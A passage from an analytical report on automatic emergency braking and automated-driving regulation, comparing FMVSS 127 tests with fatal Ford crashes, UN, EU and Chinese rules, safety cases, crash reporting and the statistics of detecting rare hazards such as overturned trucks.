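A car could pass all these tests and still fail to brake for the truck. The standard includes a false-alarm test in which the car drives over a steel plate and must not brake hard. A developer could satisfy both kinds of test by letting the car brake only when the camera confirms what the radar detects. This rule would also suppress braking for a truck whose roof the camera doesn't recognise. The required malfunction light wouldn't help either, because a camera that fails to recognise a truck is neither broken nor blocked.

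### Whether the rule covers the Ford crashes

The NTSB concludes that the two fatal Ford crashes were probably beyond what the cars' systems could do, but that FMVSS 127 addresses such circumstances: a stationary vehicle, motorway speed and darkness. This is true only in a limited sense, as a comparison with the tests shows:

| | FMVSS 127 stopped-vehicle test | Ford crash in Philadelphia | Overturned truck in Taiwan |
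|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Up to 50 mph, or 62 mph with driver braking | 72 mph | 68 mph |
| Light | Daylight | Night | Daylight |
| Side facing the car | Rear | Rear | Roof |
| Position | Centre of the lane | Left part of the lane | Across two lanes |

At 72 mph, the rule would have required the Ford to brake, but not to avoid hitting the Elantra. The NTSB acknowledges this and calls the benefit at such speeds speculative.

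The agency also states that the performance requirements apply at night with low-beam headlights. The general duty to brake does apply in darkness, but the text specifies daylight for every collision-avoidance test with a vehicle. The standard defines daylight as at least 2,000 lux and darkness as at most 0.2 lux, which leaves out dusk and most roads with street lighting. The tests therefore would not establish the NTSB's further conclusion that the rule would have required the Ford to avoid the Elantra completely at 45 mph.

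The NTSB made no claim about vehicles in unusual poses, and its conclusion doesn't extend to them because both stationary cars were upright. Carmakers may well fit better sensors to meet the rule, and these should also help detect overturned trucks, but nobody would have to check whether they do.

### The deadline

Carmakers have until 1 September 2029 to comply, and small manufacturers have a year longer. An amendment in November 2024, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), clarified the warning signals and corrected an error in a pedestrian test, but made no substantive changes.

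The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked a federal court to review the rule in January 2025. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, report that the case has been on hold since February 2025. They also quote the group's president, who predicted that the rule would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without really improving safety. NHTSA had estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year.

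On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* attributes the proposal to preliminary tests in which model year 2025 cars did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. These results give some support to Ford's claim that the weakness was not unique to its cars. NHTSA is also asking for data on needless braking.

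Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, noting that about 90% of new cars already have some form of emergency braking. But having a system is much easier than passing the rule's tests, so this figure doesn't show that the delay is unnecessary. The extension is still a proposal, and 2029 remains the legal deadline until NHTSA issues a final rule.

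### The UN, EU and Chinese rules

Regulators have mostly chosen the safety case for driverless cars. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for automated driving, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation. Under the UN Regulation, countries approve vehicles and recognise each other's approvals. Countries such as the US and China turn the Global Technical Regulation into their own law.

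GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) requires a manufacturer to run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, write a safety case, and monitor its cars after release. UN News (2026) reports that simulators and other test environments must meet strict credibility criteria, which are directly relevant to the weakest step in the worked example. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026) describes a late amendment that would require manufacturers to document the limitations of each set of simulation tools.

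The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass marks, according to minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs. None of these accounts mentions an overturned or damaged target, but an authority could still ask about one. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, notes that regulators may demand demonstrations, audits or extra tests.

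The rules are not yet in force. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as the start date, and a United Nations (2026) treaty notice allows countries to opt out of the UN Regulation. The drafting group's list of topics for future work, in GlobalAutoRegs' *Activities for 2026 and beyond*, includes improvements to the requirements for safety cases and monitoring.

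The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, and since July 2024 every new car sold there must have emergency braking. The braking test in UN Regulation 152 uses an ordinary passenger car, or a dummy of one, as the target, at no more than 60 km/h. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves on motorways but may hand control back to the driver. Its tests include "a target representing a blocked lane", which is closer to the case of an overturned truck. An authority could use a truck on its side as the target, but doesn't have to.

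China is writing its own mandatory standard. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026), on the state news site China.org.cn, reported in June that the draft was finished, was going through approval and included standardised test scenarios. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) says the standard is expected to set more detailed requirements than the UN rules for Level 4 and for Level 3, at which the car drives itself but a person must take over on request. Neither article describes the targets used in the test scenarios. If the standard does prescribe scenarios in detail, it would be the most natural place to include an overturned truck.

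### Prescribed tests or safety cases

US law favours prescribed tests because carmakers certify their own vehicles and federal safety standards must be practicable and stated in objective terms. NHTSA therefore needs tests that anyone can repeat. The agency is preparing to ask how it should assess driverless cars, and expects to use objective, repeatable tests for these too. The NTSB has supported tests at higher speeds, and Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety want FMVSS 127 kept as strict as it is.

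The case for standardised tests is strong for common hazards, because every developer takes the same test, a failure is hard to dispute, and a small agency can check a large company. But developers optimise for the scenarios on the list. The Mach-E did well in the rating tests of its day, whose top speeds were well below motorway speeds.

The UN drafting group and Philip Koopman, the engineer who led the writing of UL 4600, favour safety cases. No list of tests can include every way a truck might come to rest, but a safety case requires the developer to look for dangers that the regulator never thought of. François Guichard, secretary of the responsible UN working party, argues in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) that a common framework also gives manufacturers certainty and replaces differing national rules.

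The company that wants to sell the car writes the safety argument and selects the evidence, so the assessor has to be independent and skilled enough to find weak steps, such as one that rests on only 30 track runs. Two authorities might also judge the same case differently. The motoring federation FIA is cautious for a related reason, and its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) welcomes the rules as a beginning but not as "the definitive validation of this technology".

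Prescribed tests and a safety case would work well together for overturned trucks. A regulator could add a soft dummy truck lying on its side to the prescribed tests and choose its angle at random, as NHTSA already does with speed. A few runs would identify a system that cannot detect such a truck at all, but they would not show that misses are rare. The safety case would have to cover the rarer variations.

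### Finding what the tests missed

Some weaknesses will get past any approval process, so regulators also rely on reports from vehicles in use. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes, such as those in which someone dies or an airbag deploys, if driver assistance or automated driving was on within 30 seconds of the impact.

A company can report only the crashes it knows about. According to the NTSB, Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when investigators called. Ford's cars sent driving data to the company, but not whether an airbag had gone off. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 crash reports involving driver assistance, about 85% of the total, while nine carmakers filed fewer than ten each. In a study of model year 2023 cars from nine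 other major carmakers, more than half had the necessary equipment, so the NTSB thinks many crashes probably go unreported.

Even when a crash is reported, the available data may not show its cause. The Ford in San Antonio failed to save its driver-assistance data, and the one in Philadelphia kept only the last two seconds. If a car hit an overturned truck, two seconds of data would not show whether the camera had detected the truck at 150 metres and then lost it. In April 2026 the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require that cars automatically notify manufacturers of crashes and record what their assistance and braking systems were doing. It also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines that include top speeds based on what each system can handle.

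Recalls come later still. A US manufacturer that identifies a safety defect must notify NHTSA and fix it free of charge, and it can often update software across the whole fleet within days. That speed is valuable, but the fix may not work. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes again in autumn 2026, months after an update meant to prevent it. The public notice may also omit what the fix changed, as Waymo's did after the collisions with the towed pickup.

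Staged release limits the harm from an undiscovered fault by starting with few cars, low speeds or easy roads. It works well for common problems. For rare ones, suppose a car meets an overturned truck every 10 million miles and misses 5% of them:

| Miles driven | Trucks met, on average | Chance of at least one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| 100 million | 10 | 39% |
| 600 million | 60 | 95% |

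A million-mile trial would almost certainly go well, but the developer would learn nothing about overturned trucks from it. If the trial took place only on city streets, it would also miss the motorway encounters that matter most.

Late detections are a better warning sign than complete misses because they are more common and the car can record them. If the car detects 40% of overturned trucks late, the developer has a 95% chance of seeing at least one late detection within 75 million miles, compared with 600 million miles for a complete miss.

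A developer with many cars on the road can accumulate test miles faster by running new software in the background, where it processes the sensor data without controlling the car. A million cars driving 30 miles a day cover 600 million miles in 20 days. The software can't report a truck it fails to detect, so the developer has to look for other signs, such as a driver braking or swerving for something the software missed. Someone then has to examine the recordings of these events and recognise the truck.
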